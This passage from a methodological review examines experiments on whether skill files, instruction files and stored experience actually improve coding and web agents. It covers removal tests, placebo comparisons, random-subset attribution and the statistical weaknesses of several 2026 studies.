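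Other differences between the studies could also contribute. Li and colleagues rejected tasks where skills made no difference, and the two instruction-file studies didn't. The checks also matter, because many coding tasks check only whether the software works, and it may work equally well if the agent managed the packages with the wrong tool. None of the three studies tried a skill and an instruction file on the same tasks, so they can't show how much each difference contributes.

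### Rewriting a skill without changing its content

If a skill helps mainly by supplying knowledge the model lacks, how it presents that knowledge should matter less. Li and colleagues found that skills written as comprehensive documentation added only 0.7 points, compared with 21.5 for skills of standard length. But those skills belonged to different tasks, and the longest ones may have been for tasks where any skill would help little.

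Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, varied how skills were presented for 30 tasks from an earlier version of SkillsBench. They listed the procedures and constraints in each skill and produced four new versions from these lists: general principles, a procedure, the same procedure with one worked example, and a detailed checklist. Two models attempted every task five times in each condition, for a total of 1,800 runs. The table shows their pass rates.

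| Version of the skill | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| General principles | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Procedure | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| Procedure with an example | 62.0% | 45.3% |
| Detailed checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Having some version of the skill raised the pass rate by 18 to 36 points. Replacing the principles with a checklist changed it by +0.7 points for GPT-5.5 and −6.7 for DeepSeek, and adding the worked example changed it by +0.7 for GPT-5.5 and +1.3 for DeepSeek. These last four estimates are all compatible with no effect.

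With 30 tasks, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 16 points, so the level of detail may well matter by a few points in either direction, which a skill author would care about. GPT-5.5 also did 5.3 to 9.3 points worse with the new versions than with the original. This wasn't statistically significant either, but the rewriting may have dropped something useful, such as the original order or emphasis. Xu and Wu tried to keep the facts the same throughout, so their results suggest that these models can get what they need from several kinds of presentation, not that agents ignore what a skill contains.

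The original skills added 36 points for GPT-5.5 here, but only 15.8 and 19.7 points in the two programs that Li and colleagues tested. Xu and Wu do not settle why, though the choice of tasks is an obvious possible reason. A measured gain from a skill is meaningful only for the set of tasks tested.

*SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two layouts of a skill containing the same knowledge. One put all the instructions in a single file. The other had a short SKILL.md that pointed to supporting files, which is the layout Anthropic recommends. GPT-5.4, running in Codex, attempted 82 tasks five times in each condition. It passed 29.0% of runs without a skill, 42.0% with the single file and 46.1% with the divided skill. The 4.1-point difference between the layouts has a margin of error of 6.0 points, so it could be due to chance. The divided skill did better than the single file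 on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and equally well on 44.

The layout had a clearer effect on how the agent worked. The agent opened an average of 3.85 different parts of the skill per run, up from 1.18. Some of this increase is automatic, because a skill with several files has more parts to open. But the agent also returned to the skill more often late in the run, when it was checking and repairing its work. However, on one task, finding a planet's orbital period, the agent consulted the supporting files and applied their methods, but its results still failed the numerical check.

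### Removing one entry from a store

To find out which kinds of content matter, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model strip one kind at a time from the generated instruction files, and then reran GPT-5.2. Removing the material on testing, tools or the project's structure never changed the pass rate significantly. Without the overview of the project's structure, the pass rate on the 138 tasks fell from 68.1% to 62.3%, but that loss of eight tasks is too small to distinguish from chance in an experiment of this size (p = 0.15). Removing the material on testing did lower the average cost per task, from $0.47 to $0.37 on the 138 tasks and from $0.33 to $0.28 on the 300, so the agent had evidently been spending money on following it.

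Testing entries one by one gets expensive when a store has many of them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, removed random combinations instead. Their agents worked in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps for things like email, shopping and payments. The store for GPT-5.1 held 103 skills, mostly short rules that a model had written after earlier tasks. The measurement had three steps:

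1. Draw 12 random subsets of the store, with each skill having a 40% chance of being in any one subset.
2. Run the agent on 15 tasks with each subset, which makes 180 runs.
3. For each skill and task, take the pass rate of the runs that included the skill and subtract the pass rate of the runs that didn't.

Suppose a skill is in 5 of the 12 subsets, and the agent passes a task in 3 of those 5 runs and in 2 of the other 7. The skill's score on that task is 3/5 − 2/7, or about +0.31. Every run provides information about all 103 skills, whereas removing them one at a time would take 103 separate sets of runs. The other skills in each subset are chosen at random, so their influence should average out over many subsets. The score estimates a skill's effect alongside a random 40% of the store, which may differ from its effect in the full store.

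One rule in the store requires the agent to check that names in a note match its contacts unambiguously before it requests money through Venmo, a payment app. The rule's scores over the 15 tasks ranged from +0.50 for sorting out shared expenses, where names can be ambiguous, to −0.67 for work in a single app, where looking up contacts wastes effort. Its average was only −0.03 because the positive and negative scores nearly cancelled out. Wang and colleagues report that the scores of over 90% of the skills varied by more than 0.40 between tasks. They conclude that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

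### How much of the variation is noise

The explanation for the Venmo rule is plausible, but each of its scores rests on just 12 runs. If the agent passes a task about half the time, the standard deviation of a score, which is its typical error, comes to

√(¼ × (1/5 + 1/7)) ≈ 0.29

A skill that had no effect on any task would still get 15 scores scattered around zero. With a typical error of 0.29, the highest and lowest of these scores would be about 1.0 apart on average. For the Venmo rule they are 1.17 apart. Noise alone could therefore produce scores much like these, especially since Wang and colleagues picked this rule as an example from 103. The noise is smaller on tasks that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails, so 1.0 is a fairly high estimate of the average gap.

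The paper's own statistical checks support this concern. In simulations, a skill whose effect didn't vary exceeded the 0.40 threshold almost every time, so the finding that over 90% of skills exceed it is no evidence that their effects vary. With 12 subsets, the method would also detect a true effect of 0.30 on a single task only 38.5% of the time, compared with 98% with 50 subsets.

Wang and colleagues reply that the scores were useful in practice. For each new task, they found the eight most similar of the 15 original tasks, averaged each skill's scores on those, and hid the skills that seemed likely to do harm. On 168 new tasks, this raised GPT-5.1's pass rate from 69.9% to 77.4%, a gain of about 13 tasks. Hiding the skills with the most positive scores instead lowered performance by 4.7 points. If the scores were pure noise, it shouldn't matter which skills were hidden, so this is reasonable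 evidence that the scores contain some real information. Averaging over eight tasks also makes each decision less noisy than one based on a single score.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They show that the hidden skills had lower scores than the rest, but they chose those skills because their scores were low. When they resample the 12 subsets, about 70% of scores keep their sign, which they compare with 50% for chance. Resampling the same data would usually reproduce a score's sign even if the score were pure noise, so 50% is too low a standard.

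So the store likely contains rules that help on some tasks and hurt on others. Twelve runs per task aren't enough to identify them, and the scores of +0.50 and −0.67 are a poor basis for deciding what to do with the Venmo rule.

### Redundant rules

Removing one rule at a time can be misleading even without noise. Suppose the release-notes skill has its usual line about the footer code, and the project's AGENTS.md also has the line "Release notes always end with RN-7Q4." The agent adds the code if it reads either line, so it still adds the code when only one is removed.

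| Lines present | Release notes with the code |
|---|---|
| Both | 100% |
| Only the line in the skill | 100% |
| Only the line in AGENTS.md | 100% |
| Neither | 0% |

Deleting only the line in the skill changes nothing, and neither does deleting only the line in AGENTS.md. Both tests are accurate, but they make each line look useless, so an editor who acts on both results will delete both lines. The code will then disappear from the release notes, because the agent needs at least one of the two lines.

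The opposite can also happen. If one line is "End with the team's footer code" and another gives the code as RN-7Q4, deleting either line removes the code from the release notes. Each line then appears responsible for the whole effect, and adding the two effects would count the same footer twice.

Random subsets partly solve the problem of duplicates. With the 40% chance of inclusion that Wang and colleagues used, runs that include the line in the skill always produce the code. Runs that leave it out produce the code only when they include the line in AGENTS.md, 40% of the time. The line in the skill therefore scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, whereas deleting it from the full store would have shown zero. Deleting every pair would reveal such duplicates directly, but a store of 103 skills has 5,253 pairs. It is more practical to read through the store for overlapping rules and delete those together in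 one test.

Duplicates can also exist outside the store. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, generated instruction files didn't help while the project still had its documentation, but seemed to help a little once the documentation was removed. The result of a removal test therefore depends on what else the agent could read at the time. A team might delete AGENTS.md after finding that it makes no difference, and months later delete an old README that contained the same information. The agent would then lose that information altogether, even though the original test was sound.

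## Replacing the text with irrelevant, random or reordered text

Deleting a skill removes its instructions, but it also removes a block of text from the model's context. Adding a third condition, in which the agent loads placebo text, splits the total effect measured by a removal test into two parts. The presence effect is the difference in results between placebo text and no text, and the content effect is the difference between the real text and placebo text.

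### Data-science skills and office supplies

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* tested all three conditions on 56 short tasks in four areas: cleaning tables, querying databases, running statistical tests, and writing reports in a fixed format. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each area, and nobody edited them. Nine configurations of older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, answered each task three times per condition, each time in a single reply without tools. The outcome counted as a pass if at least two of the three answers passed, which gives 56 × 9 = 504 outcomes per condition.

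The models passed 68.3% with no skill, 66.9% with a skill about setting up office supplies, and 67.5% with the real skill:

(67.5 − 68.3) = (66.9 − 68.3) + (67.5 − 66.9)

−0.8 = −1.4 + 0.6

The 95% confidence intervals in the table show roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The last column shows how many outcomes changed from fail to pass and from pass to fail.

| Effect | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Improved / worsened |
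|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | −1.4 points | −3.4 to +0.6 | 14 / 21 |
| Content | +0.6 points | −2.2 to +3.4 | 26 / 23 |
| Total | −0.8 points | −3.8 to +2.0 | 19 / 23 |

All three intervals include zero. The results make an average content effect of five or ten points very unlikely on these tasks, but they are consistent with a benefit or a loss of two points.

A content effect near zero doesn't mean that the models ignored the skills. Replacing the office-supply skill with the real one changed 49 outcomes, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes are probably chance, since the three replies disagreed with one another in about 7% of cases in the main experiment. But the study also traces one failure to the skill's text, which means the model used the file in the causal sense. The task was to fill in missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown",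 while the skill's reference notes recommended copying the value from the row above and writing "UNKNOWN" in capitals. The answer followed the task and passed when the notes were absent, but followed the notes and failed when they were included.

The study then added a sentence after the skill telling the models that the task takes priority. This recovered 12 of the 23 passes that the skill had turned into failures, but produced 8 new failures on tasks that the models had passed both with and without the skill. The pass rate rose to 68.7%, again indistinguishable from the rate without a skill.

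The tasks also left little room for a good skill to help. Without a skill, the models already passed 97.6% of the reporting tasks and 88.9% of the database queries. Only 17 of the 56 tasks had a pass rate between 30% and 80% without a skill. The study didn't include an expert-written skill, so we don't know whether one would have measurably improved results on these tasks.

### When only the skill contains the answer

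*SkillCenter*, which describes a library of 216,938 skills, compares each model's performance with no skill, with three skills from a keyword search of the library, and with three irrelevant skills of the same length. This main comparison uses algorithmic and data-processing tasks, from about 450 to nearly 2,000 per model. A separate set of 260 small tasks depends on arbitrary conventions, such as a made-up checksum, that only one skill explains. The last column shows the pass rate on these tasks when the model got that skill.

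| Model | No skill | Irrelevant skills | Retrieved skills | Convention tasks, with the needed skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 84% | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 93% | 92% | 99% |

On the ordinary tasks, the retrieved skills never beat the irrelevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did significantly worse with retrieved skills than with none. Most of that loss also appeared with irrelevant skills, so it seems to come from having any skill text loaded, whatever the text says.

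On the convention tasks, every model scored 0% with no skill, with irrelevant skills and with retrieved skills. The presence effect was zero, and the content effect was 72 to 100 points. A second test used 18 real skills from the library. These skills recorded details of scientific studies, such as the dose of a reagent or the number of participants. When asked for those details, the models scored 61% to 78% with the right skill and again scored 0% in the other three conditions.

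These tasks are close to looking something up in a supplied text, and the models answered in a single reply, so an ordinary skill is unlikely to produce gains this large. The tasks are useful as a check on the method, because the same models, given text in the same way, showed a very large content effect when the text contained something they needed and didn't know.

The comparison between retrieved and irrelevant skills is weaker than it looks, because the keyword search covered only the skills' titles. In the test with scientific details, the library contained the right skill, but the search returned skills such as a TensorFlow recipe and a guide to a monitoring tool. If the search did similarly badly on the ordinary tasks, many of the "retrieved" skills were also irrelevant, and the experiment was partly comparing irrelevant skills with each other.

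The same contrast appears within a single file. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, collected old and new versions of real skills in which a maintainer had added a rule naming a command, file or identifier. They wrote requests that needed the rule and checked whether the answer contained the right name. For four small models, adding only the rule to the old version produced about two-thirds of the gain from the whole revision. Adding the same amount of unrelated text as the revision had no detectable effect. Adding a sentence that mentioned the name without stating the rule helped, but the rule itself raised compliance by another 15 points.

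### What extra text does on its own

Zhang points out in the review of skill evaluations that a larger context can improve or worsen an agent's behavior even when the agent has picked the right skill.

In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested replacing skills with irrelevant ones in longer programming work. They used 50 web projects, each a chain of 20 tasks in which later tasks build on earlier ones. The agent gets two attempts at each task, and the chain ends if both fail. They paired 31 public skills with projects that used the same technology, which gave 117 pairs, and ran each pair three times per condition. The placebo was a skill for a different technology, within 5% of the real skill's length. The table shows the effects on the pass rate in percentage points.

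| Model | Presence effect | Content effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −3.3 | −0.9 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −3.5 | +1.2 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.6 | −1.4 | −2.0 |

Yang and Fan conclude that any long text distracts Sonnet and Qwen, while the content of the skills misleads GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. The evidence for distraction is fairly good, since the confidence intervals for the presence effects in Sonnet and Qwen exclude zero. The claim about misleading content rests on effects of about one point. Differences that small between averages are fragile even with 117 pairs, because Sonnet's overall pass rate without any skill varied by 4.4 points across the three repetitions.

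If their reading is right, a team using Sonnet 4 would want shorter skills, while a team using GPT-5.1 would want to look at what its skills recommend. A removal test would have shown both teams a small loss, but not which remedy they needed.

The averages also hide cases where the skill's content mattered. For a project that builds a pull-to-refresh widget, Sonnet's pass rate was 0% both without a skill and with the placebo, because it kept creating an empty box that the test treated as invisible. The pass rate was 18% with the real skill, which had a rule about giving page elements both text and explicit visibility settings. In another project, a React skill made things worse. A test failed because a button and a heading both read "Create Blog". Without the skill, the agent renamed the button "Submit" and continued. With it, the agent followed the skill's naming convention and chose "Create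 Blog Post", which still clashed with the heading and ended the chain.

İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, found a large effect in the other direction. The skill draws on the philosopher Karl Popper and instructs the model to treat its program as a hypothesis and look for tests that would refute it. A very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, attempted 164 short programming problems eight times each, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed. The model solved 34.8% with no skill, 54.3% with a placebo, and 56.7% with either the skill's headings alone or the full skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 95% and 97% in all four conditions, too close to 100% to show a difference.

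So the Popperian procedure added no measurable benefit beyond that of its own headings. But İşcan's placebo was general advice on good programming, matched in length to the skill, rather than irrelevant text, and the gain of 19.5 points may well have come from that advice. The version with headings alone also kept the skill's requirements for the form of the answer, which a model this small could easily need. The experiment is good evidence that the Popperian procedure was dispensable, but showing that any text of that length would have worked as well would require a placebo on an unrelated subject.

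### Random rules that matched expert rules

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that the content of instruction files hardly matters, in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. They tested instruction files with Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes from real Python projects. They first ran every task three times without rules and kept 58 that the agent solved once or twice. Tasks that an agent always or never solves can't show whether a file helps.

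They then ran the 58 tasks once in each of eight conditions, changing only the contents of CLAUDE.md. The last column compares each condition with the run that had no rules.

| Rules in CLAUDE.md | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Tasks gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 50.0% | |
| Curated: hand-written good practice | 37 | 63.8% | 14 / 6 |
| Random: three community files drawn by chance | 37 | 63.8% | 12 / 4 |
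| Popular: community files with the most stars | 35 | 60.3% | 18 / 12 |
| Mismatched: for another field, such as React | 34 | 58.6% | 15 / 10 |
| Matched: for the same field as the task | 33 | 56.9% | 11 / 7 |
| Shuffled: the popular rules, sentences reordered | 33 | 56.9% | 13 / 9 |
| Native: community CLAUDE.md files, unconverted | 33 | 56.9% | 15 / 11 |

Random rules did exactly as well as curated ones, and rules for the wrong field did slightly better than rules for the right one. Performance did not differ significantly across the eight conditions (p = 0.697).

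Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to what they call context priming, in which structured text on roughly the right topic nudges the model to work more carefully, whatever the text recommends. They see a parallel with earlier findings by Webson and Pavlick and by Min and colleagues. If this explanation is right, the presence effect should be positive and the content effect close to zero.

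The design can't separate those effects cleanly, though, because none of the seven files contained irrelevant text. Even the random files were rules that developers had written for coding agents, so they could easily have included advice that also appears in hand-written sets, such as running the tests or keeping changes small. Rules for React projects can contain the same kind of general advice. If all the files shared a few useful rules, they would all help about equally because of that shared content.

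Shuffling was also a mild intervention. Zhang and colleagues moved whole sentences, so a rule such as "do not refactor unrelated code" kept its meaning. Order matters little in a list of independent rules, whereas the release-notes skill needs its steps in sequence. The fair comparison for the shuffled file is the popular file it came from, and their results differed by two tasks out of 58. This is some evidence that sentence order in a rule file isn't critical, but very little evidence about whether the agent reads the sentences.

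### Seven comparisons with one baseline

No single file beat the run without rules by a statistically significant margin. The closest was the random file, with p = 0.077. The claim that rules help rests on the fact that all seven files came out ahead. If each file had an even chance of beating the baseline, the probability of seven wins out of seven would be

(1/2)⁷ = 1/128 ≈ 0.008

Zhang and colleagues report this p-value from a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that rules help. A two-sided test, which also considers the possibility that they harm, would double it to 0.016.

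The larger problem is that the calculation treats the seven wins as independent, like coin tosses, but they all use the same 29 passes as their baseline. If the agent happened to do badly in the run without rules, every file would look good.

A better estimate of the probability that all seven files win by luck is about 12.5%. If the files made no difference, the eight results would be draws from the same distribution, and each would have the same chance of being the lowest. The run without rules would then come last about one time in eight, so the seven wins are far from convincing evidence that the files make a difference.

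The study's other experiments suggest that the run was unlucky. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the same agent passed 60.3% with the same empty rules file, about ten points more than in the first. Zhang and colleagues call this an average over three runs, although their total of 19 conditions seems to allow only one. Against a baseline of 60.3%, the curated and random files are ahead by two tasks each, the popular file is level, and the other four are behind. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the two baselines and attribute part of it to random variation between runs.

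That second experiment varied the number of rules from 0 to 50. The pass rate stayed between 59% and 67% with no clear trend. The choice of rules seemed to matter more than their number. With a single rule in the file, the pass rate differed by up to 17 points depending on which rule was drawn. If context priming were strong, the pass rate should rise between an empty file and a file with several rules.

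Another experiment used 35 tasks and 18 hand-written rules. The agent passed 65.7% of the tasks with all 18 rules, and between 68.6% and 74.3% in five separate runs without rules. Concluding from this that the rules do harm would be just as unsafe. The same sign test would give (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, but all five comparisons share a single run with rules.

The finding that the choice of rules made no detectable difference to the pass rate still holds. The stronger claim that any reasonable text improves an agent's work depends on one low baseline, and Yang and Fan's results for irrelevant skills suggest the opposite. Even the first finding is limited, because Zhang and colleagues estimate that tests of this size can only detect effects of about 15 points or more. A curated file could therefore be several points better than a random one without the tests detecting it. They also say that they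 tested only one agent with one model on one kind of task.

### Prohibitions and positive rules

The title *Guardrails Beat Guidance* refers to a separate claim about individual rules. Zhang and colleagues started with the 18 hand-written rules, removed one rule at a time, and reran the 35 tasks, each worth 2.9 points.

Three removals lowered the pass rate by more than five points. All three removed rules were prohibitions: against refactoring unrelated code (seven fewer tasks passed), installing new dependencies (three fewer) and modifying unrelated files (two fewer). Four removals raised the pass rate by more than five points, and all four removed rules were positive instructions: follow the existing code style, read the test files, handle edge cases, and preserve backward compatibility. The remaining 11 removals changed the result by one task or not at all.

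Zhang and colleagues suggest that a capable agent already knows how to program, so a positive rule adds work that competes with the task, while a prohibition has an effect only when the agent is about to do something unhelpful. This is plausible. If the type of rule didn't matter, the probability of such a perfect split among seven rules would be 0.029.

The split depends on the threshold. Thresholds of three and five points select the same seven rules. At seven points, the rule about unrelated files is excluded and the p-value rises to 0.067. At ten points, one prohibition and three positive rules remain, with p = 0.25. A test that uses all 18 results without a threshold gives about 0.13. The set also contained two more prohibitions, one against adding unrequested documentation or formatting and one against changing the build settings. Removing either one improved the result by one task.

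Only the removal of the rule against refactoring unrelated code produced an individually significant result (p = 0.016). With 18 rules to test, luck alone would produce at least one result that strong up to about a quarter of the time. The size of the drop is also odd, because the file still contained two overlapping rules, "Make minimal, targeted changes" and "Do not modify files unrelated to the issue". Such overlap normally makes removing any one rule look harmless. The removed rule may have done something that the other two didn't, but a lucky run with the full set or an unlucky one without this rule would explain the drop equally well.

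Two of the paper's other experiments fit the claim poorly. One compared groups of ten rules on the 58 tasks. The agent passed 63.8% of the tasks with process rules, such as running the tests before committing, and 60.3% with safety rules, which are the prohibitions. It passed 56.9% with style rules and 53.4% with architecture rules. None of these differences is significant, but if the claim were right, the prohibitions should have had the highest pass rate.

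The other experiment supplied each of the 18 rules alone, on 17 tasks that the agent normally solves. The rule against installing dependencies was among the three worst. The agent failed four tasks when given only that rule, even though removing it from the full set had also made the agent fail three. With 14 of the 18 rules, the agent failed at least two tasks, but it also failed two in a rerun with no rules at all.

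Rules can also interact, so their separate effects may not predict the effect of a whole file. In one pair that Zhang and colleagues tested, the agent passed 71.4% of tasks without rules, 54.3% with one rule, 65.7% with the other, and 71.4% with both. Adding the separate effects predicts 48.6% with both. Each figure comes from one run of 35 tasks, so some of that gap is surely noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rules shouldn't be selected by testing them one at a time, which seems sound whether the gap comes from interaction or noise.

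Yang and Fan independently tested five pairs of skill and project in which the skill had helped, and removed the positive rules, the prohibitions or the example code. Averaged over four models, the prohibitions contributed 3.1 points (95% confidence interval −3.3 to +9.8), the positive rules 0.0 (−5.1 to +4.9) and the examples −0.7 (−5.6 to +3.6). All three intervals include zero.

Yang and Fan also report a p-value of 0.008 for the prohibitions, based on individual tasks. The agents passed 111 tasks only with the prohibitions present and 74 only without them. This test assumes that tasks are independent, but in these projects failing one task ends the chain and counts as failing every task after it, so one early mistake can add many tasks to the count. The confidence intervals are more reliable because they use whole projects as the unit.

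Much of the average came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Without it, the prohibitions contributed 6.1 points, the positive rules 4.6 and the examples 4.2, and all three intervals were above zero. Two studies therefore give weak support to the idea that prohibitions help. There is much less evidence that positive rules do harm, since they helped three of Yang and Fan's four models. The type of task may also matter. Zhang and colleagues note that bug-fixing benchmarks reward small patches, which a rule against refactoring encourages.

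### One-line prompts against skills

Zhang and colleagues propose a sharper test of context priming: comparing full rule files with a single sentence such as "follow best practices". The programmer Dan Luu published a similar test, *agentic testing*, in September 2026. He had Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol write a Rust implementation of Zstd, a data compression format. In 26 conditions, the request ended with at most a short instruction, usually to use a particular testing tool or technique. One of these added nothing, and another added "Make no mistakes". Four more conditions supplied a skill about testing. Luu ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort settings and scored it by the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

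Agents told "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than agents given no added text. Luu had predicted with 95% confidence that the phrase wouldn't help, and on inspecting the runs found them indistinguishable from the default ones. This is evidence against the loosest version of context priming, in which merely reminding an agent to be careful improves its work. But the phrase is a three-word joke rather than a structured rule file, so the result doesn't show whether longer texts help through priming.

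Agents given no added instruction also scored well above the average of all conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that almost any on-topic instruction helps. Most of the instructions named a respectable technique. The agents typically applied it superficially, for instance by proving properties unrelated to the likely bugs, and relied on the ordinary tests they would have written anyway.

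All three skills that Codex had found for the job scored lower than when nothing was added. One was the official skill for Hegel, a testing library. Compared with a one-line instruction to use Hegel, the skill raised the cost by 26% at medium effort and 41% at the higher setting, and the results were no more correct. Part of the extra cost came from repeatedly reading more than 20,000 tokens of text, and part from additional work that the skill prescribed.

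A five-point skill that Luu wrote in a couple of minutes scored highest. It was meant to steer agents away from specific bad habits, such as testing with random input that the program immediately rejects. Its content may have helped, since more of the agents wrote somewhat meaningful tests. But with 30 conditions, one could come first by chance, and Luu warns against reading much into the ranking. The agents also almost never followed one of the skill's main instructions, to work out risky results again in a fresh context.

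The ECC skill for testing Rust code scored almost as well on average as adding nothing, but that average includes runs that the skill hardly affected. In 7 of its 160 runs the agent never opened the skill, and in 9 it opened the skill late and was barely affected. All 16 of these runs passed every test, while the runs in which the skill had a real influence scored below average. Luu infers that the skill did harm. That may be right, but the agents chose when to read the skill, and the runs in which they read it late or never may have differed in other ways.

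A revised version of Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* reports broadly similar results on a second task, the email protocol IMAP, with 40 runs per condition. The instruction to use test-driven development, which means writing tests before the code they check, did poorly on both tasks, but it was also one of the instructions that most clearly changed what the agents did. On Zstd, they wrote twice as many tests as usual, and in 67 of 160 runs they had failing tests in place before writing much of the program, compared with none of 160 by default. But many of the tests were too easy. One part of the format splits data into four streams, and agents often tested it with four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up would still pass.

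## Emptying, shuffling and corrupting an agent's stored experience

In most of the experiments so far, someone else wrote the file before the agent started work. Some agents instead build their own store of experience. After a task, the program around the model saves text about the run, then adds it to the context when a similar task comes up. Researchers call these agents self-evolving, but the model's weights never change, so any improvement has to come through the stored text.

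Stored experience comes in two forms, raw and condensed. Raw experience is a step-by-step record of an earlier run, with each action and what the agent saw next. Condensed experience is a short lesson that a model has drawn from such records. For example, an agent that has bought a lamp online could store every search and click, or the lesson "Check the size before ordering." Lessons take up less of the context, are much easier for a person to read, and look a lot like the rules in a skill file.

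Zhao and colleagues altered raw records and condensed lessons to test whether agents depend on them. They concluded that agents rely on the raw records but often disregard or misinterpret the condensed lessons, even when those lessons are the only stored experience available.

### Four systems and seven interventions

The study covered four systems:

- The agent in *ExpeL* (2023) first practices on training tasks, retrying the ones it fails. It then works with a fixed store, and each new task comes with general lessons and the most similar successful records.
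- Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory after every task. It keeps heuristics, partial solutions and bits of code, and retrieves the three most similar earlier problems with their answers.
- ReasoningBank stores only lessons. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and one to five sentences of advice, and the agent gets the three closest matches.
- G-Memory serves several agents working together. It holds records that people selected, records that the agents collected themselves, and lessons.

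The final version of the study by Zhao and colleagues covers 13 language models and nine main sets of tasks. Four of these test factual knowledge or science, and two test mathematics. The other three are the household game ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop, and WebArena, where the agent operates realistic websites.

The paper illustrates the interventions with one ExpeL task, finding out why a Russian grand duke's wife died. In the stored record, an agent searches Wikipedia for two men to work out which of them died first. The two stored lessons are to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous and to add context to a search that keeps failing.

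| Experience | Intervention | What the agent gets in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Empty | "Here are some examples:" with nothing after it |
| Raw | Shuffle | The same record, with the final answer moved ahead of the two searches |
| Raw | Irrelevant | A question about a person's birthplace, searches for two mathematicians, and the answer "yes" |
| Condensed | Empty | The sentence that introduces the lessons, with nothing after it |
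| Condensed | Corrupt | The same lessons with two words missing, three replaced by markers such as `CORRUPTED_561`, and two error markers added |
| Condensed | Irrelevant | "Literature contains various genres and styles" and "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Condensed | Filler | `... $$$ ###` and `*** ... ***` |

In separate runs, the experimenters also removed each kind of experience completely.

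### Records mattered more than lessons

With GPT-4o in ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, removing the raw records substantially lowered success on most tasks. Emptying them or replacing them with irrelevant ones had a similar effect. Removing or altering the lessons usually made little difference. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in six Qwen3 models ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models solved more tasks but weren't noticeably more sensitive to the lessons.

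Qwen3-235B, running in G-Memory, solved 78.4% of 134 ALFWorld tasks with its normal memory. After the experimenters replaced the human-selected records with irrelevant ones, it solved 47.8%, which is 41 fewer tasks. When they replaced the lessons with symbols instead, it solved 77.6%, which is one fewer. Emptying the records that the agents had collected themselves lowered the score by 6.8 points, or about nine tasks, which could be due to chance.

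Some sets of tasks don't fit the pattern. On the science and engineering questions, agents were about equally sensitive to changes in records and lessons. Damage to the records also mattered less on FEVER, which asks whether factual claims are true, than in ALFWorld.

An earlier removal test suggests the opposite on one task. *ExpeL* reports that its agent solved 39% of HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, when it had both lessons and records. It solved 36% with lessons alone and 31% with records alone. In ALFWorld, records alone did better than lessons alone (55% against 50%), and the two together reached 59%. Adding lessons to the records gained eight points on HotpotQA and four in ALFWorld. The models were older, and gains this small may not be reliable, but they don't suggest that the lessons were useless.

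### When lessons are all the agent has

An agent with both records and lessons might neglect the lessons because the records are more useful. ReasoningBank has no records, so this explanation can't apply to it. Zhao and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four WebArena sites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum and a map.

Removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four sites. But corrupting them, replacing them with irrelevant statements or filling the space with symbols made little difference, and sometimes the agent did slightly better. Two smaller Qwen3 models also performed about as well with altered lessons as with real ones. The agents seemed to benefit from having some text there, almost regardless of its content.

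It isn't obvious how a row of dollar signs could help an agent use a website. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may respond to the block of text or its style. The introductory sentence could also contribute. In the ExpeL example, this sentence is an instruction to use the items that follow as references, and only complete removal deletes it. The right baseline for the symbols is therefore a prompt that keeps the introduction and nothing after it.

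The presence effect may also be partly luck. If removing the lessons made no difference, the agent would still do worse without them on all four sites one time in sixteen. The lack of a difference between real lessons and symbols matters more, because it doesn't depend on the runs without lessons.

### Vague or misleading lessons

Zhao and colleagues propose three reasons for the weak effect of lessons: the lessons are poor, the model attends more to other parts of its context, and some tasks don't require them.

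To study the quality of the lessons, Zhao and colleagues looked at WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three groups. In the first, the lesson distracted the agent from what the user wanted. In the second, the agent relied on a wrong assumption about the page or the procedure. In the third, it reached a conclusion without checking it.

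| Model and site | Drawn away from the task | Wrong assumption | Jumped to a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, shop | 45.2% | 32.3% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, administration | 40.9% | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, forum | 26.7% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, map | 18.8% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 79.2% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, administration | 75.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
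| Qwen3-32B, forum | 61.9% | 9.5% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, map | 74.1% | 11.1% | 14.8% |

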